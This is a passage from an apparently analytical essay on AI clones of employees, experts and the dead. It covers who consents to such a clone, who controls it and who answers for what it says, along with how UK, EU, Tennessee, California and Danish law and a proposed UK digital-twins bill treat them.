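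A start-up called Sensay, also described by The Straits Times, plans to sell companies AI versions of employees who are leaving. The employee being copied and the company using the clone have different interests. The company already has the employee's emails, and an employee who needs a good reference may find it hard to refuse. A fair agreement would set a fee and an end date, and specify whether the clone can advise on projects that began after the employee left.

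The dead can't be asked about new uses. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes the case of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, made an AI avatar of him from family photos and a YouTube video, and it addressed the judge at the shooter's sentencing in 2025. The judge imposed 10½ years, more than the prosecution had requested. In September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence but not the manslaughter conviction, holding that the trial court had made a "fundamental error" by allowing the video and relying on it.

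The avatar was closer to a deepfake than a clone, because Wales wrote its words. She left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would have said. The avatar didn't forgive the shooter or ask for a particular sentence. A clone trained on Pelkey's messages would probably have said whether he forgave the shooter and what sentence he wanted, if someone had asked. Kathleen Coleman, a Harvard classicist who spoke at the same event as Wales, warned that "nobody is ever completely predictable," however sure a relative may be. Her objection applies more strongly to a clone, because a relative can leave out what she is unsure of.

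Some people now make chatbots of themselves for their families to use after they die. This shows that they wanted a clone, but it may not show how they wanted it used. They should also decide who may talk to it, which subjects are off limits and when the family should delete it. Companies that offer to preserve someone's "essence" forever, as Annoni and colleagues report of one firm, make it easy to overlook deletion.

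Companies can easily copy experts without their consent because the experts' published work already shows their judgment. A writing program might sell comments on customers' drafts in the name of a well-known editor. Anyone may learn from the editor's books, but the program's customers are paying for this editor's judgment and will blame the editor for bad advice. A label such as "inspired by" makes clear that the editor didn't write the comments, but customers could still assume that the editor agreed to the product.

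| Clone or avatar | Who decides to make it | Who decides how to use it | Who checks its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' clones | Researchers, with the participant's consent | Researchers who approve applications; participants can withdraw | Participants can, in a log |
| Clones from an open dataset | Anyone who downloads the data | Whoever made the clone | Nobody has to |
| An executive's own clone | The executive | The executive | The executive, if they choose to |
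| Pelkey's avatar | His family | His family and the court | His sister wrote them |
| An expert cloned without permission | The company | The company and its customers | Nobody has to |

### Who answers for a clone's words

McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare clones to legal proxies, such as someone who makes decisions for another person under a power of attorney. A court can question a human proxy who goes beyond their instructions and order them to pay damages. A clone has no money and can't be punished, so a person or company has to be responsible for what it says.

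When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. That chatbot didn't imitate anyone in particular, but the same reasoning seems right for a clone. If an executive's clone tells an employee to sign a contract that the executive would have refused, the employee shouldn't bear the loss. An executive who doesn't want that risk can announce that the clone can't approve anything.

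People who deploy clones of themselves should also answer for the faults those clones repeat on a larger scale. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine someone prone to offensive comments who runs copies of themselves on several dating sites. Perfectly faithful copies might offend far more people than their owner could alone.

Elena didn't release her clone or choose the questions it was asked, so she shouldn't have to answer for anything it says. The researchers who use it should be responsible for that, and they shouldn't quote it as if Elena had spoken.

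It is harder to divide responsibility between the company that uses a clone and the developer of the underlying model. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticizes how freely large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever can best prevent the harm. For a clone, that would often be the developer if the model invents a crime, but the deployer if the clone repeats a private detail that someone should have removed from the data.

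### Whether the law protects more than a face and a voice

**Data protection law** in Britain and the European Union covers much of a person's attitudes and judgment. It applies to any information about an identifiable living person, and its definition of profiling includes the automated prediction of someone's preferences, interests and behavior. Political opinions, religious beliefs and health get extra protection. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this protection extends to information that reveals these characteristics only indirectly. An answer about discrimination from Elena's clone could therefore count as sensitive data about her, at least if it reveals her politics, even though she never gave that answer herself.

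The law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous," so a general agreement to take part in research does not count as permission for everything. People can also withdraw their consent. Honoring a withdrawal is simple when the clone is a transcript in a prompt, because the builder can delete the transcript, but hard when the person's answers have helped train a model shared by thousands of people.

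Consent is only one of several grounds on which an organization may use personal data, and some of the others don't require asking the person. The law also doesn't protect people who have died.

Digital-replica rules are mostly narrower. Onwurah's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* summarizes several of them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act gives people a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, which their heirs inherit. Denmark, by Onwurah's account, has given its citizens rights over their face, voice and body, and requires platforms to act quickly on requests to take down imitations. Neither description includes a person's opinions or way of deciding. An editor whose clone is sold under their name as a writing program might have a claim in Tennessee, but the law probably wouldn't cover the same clone sold without the name.

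California's two laws of 2024 likewise define a digital replica as a highly realistic copy of someone's voice or visual likeness. One of them does separate consent to a replica from consent to its uses. A contract can't let a replica replace someone's work unless the contract describes the intended uses reasonably specifically, or a lawyer or union represented the person. This rule would be sensible for the tutor's clone too, but a clone that only writes text isn't a replica under the laws' definition.

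The UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) would ban digital twins made without the person's explicit consent. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, introduced it in September 2026. Her provisional definition of a digital twin includes simulations of "cognitive performance" with characteristics such as personality, values and preferences, and the bill's long title refers to software that models a person's "preferences or behaviours."

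| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Face and voice | Attitudes and judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU data protection law | In force | Yes | Yes, as personal data, but often without a need for consent |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force | Yes, and name | No |
| California's 2024 laws | In force | Yes | No |
| Danish likeness rules | Adopted, by Onwurah's account | Yes, and body | No |
| UK digital twins bill | Not law | Yes | Yes |

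The bill is aimed mainly at technology platforms. Chi Onwurah MP (2026) objects to "stealth-twinning," in which companies model people from their friends, likes and purchases to predict their behavior and target advertising. She wants the bill to cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. That would include ordinary recommendation systems, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues exclude from their definition because these systems predict what someone will like and don't act in the person's place. A rule this broad might also weaken consent if people had to click through requests on every shopping site and stopped reading them.

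Onwurah's bill is unlikely to pass. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, judged that it would need government support. Onwurah used the ten-minute rule, which lets a member introduce a bill with a short speech but gives it no priority for later debate. Few bills without such priority go any further, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks bills. The UK Parliament record from September listed the second reading for November 13, but the agenda for that day, in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026), lists 22 other private members' bills and not this one.

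Even if the bill passed, it might not protect the people in the hardest cases. Onwurah proposes exemptions from the consent requirement, such as for educational research and deceased people. Depending on how Parliament worded the exemptions, researchers might not need Elena's explicit consent, and a company could build a chatbot of someone's grandfather without showing that he had agreed to it.
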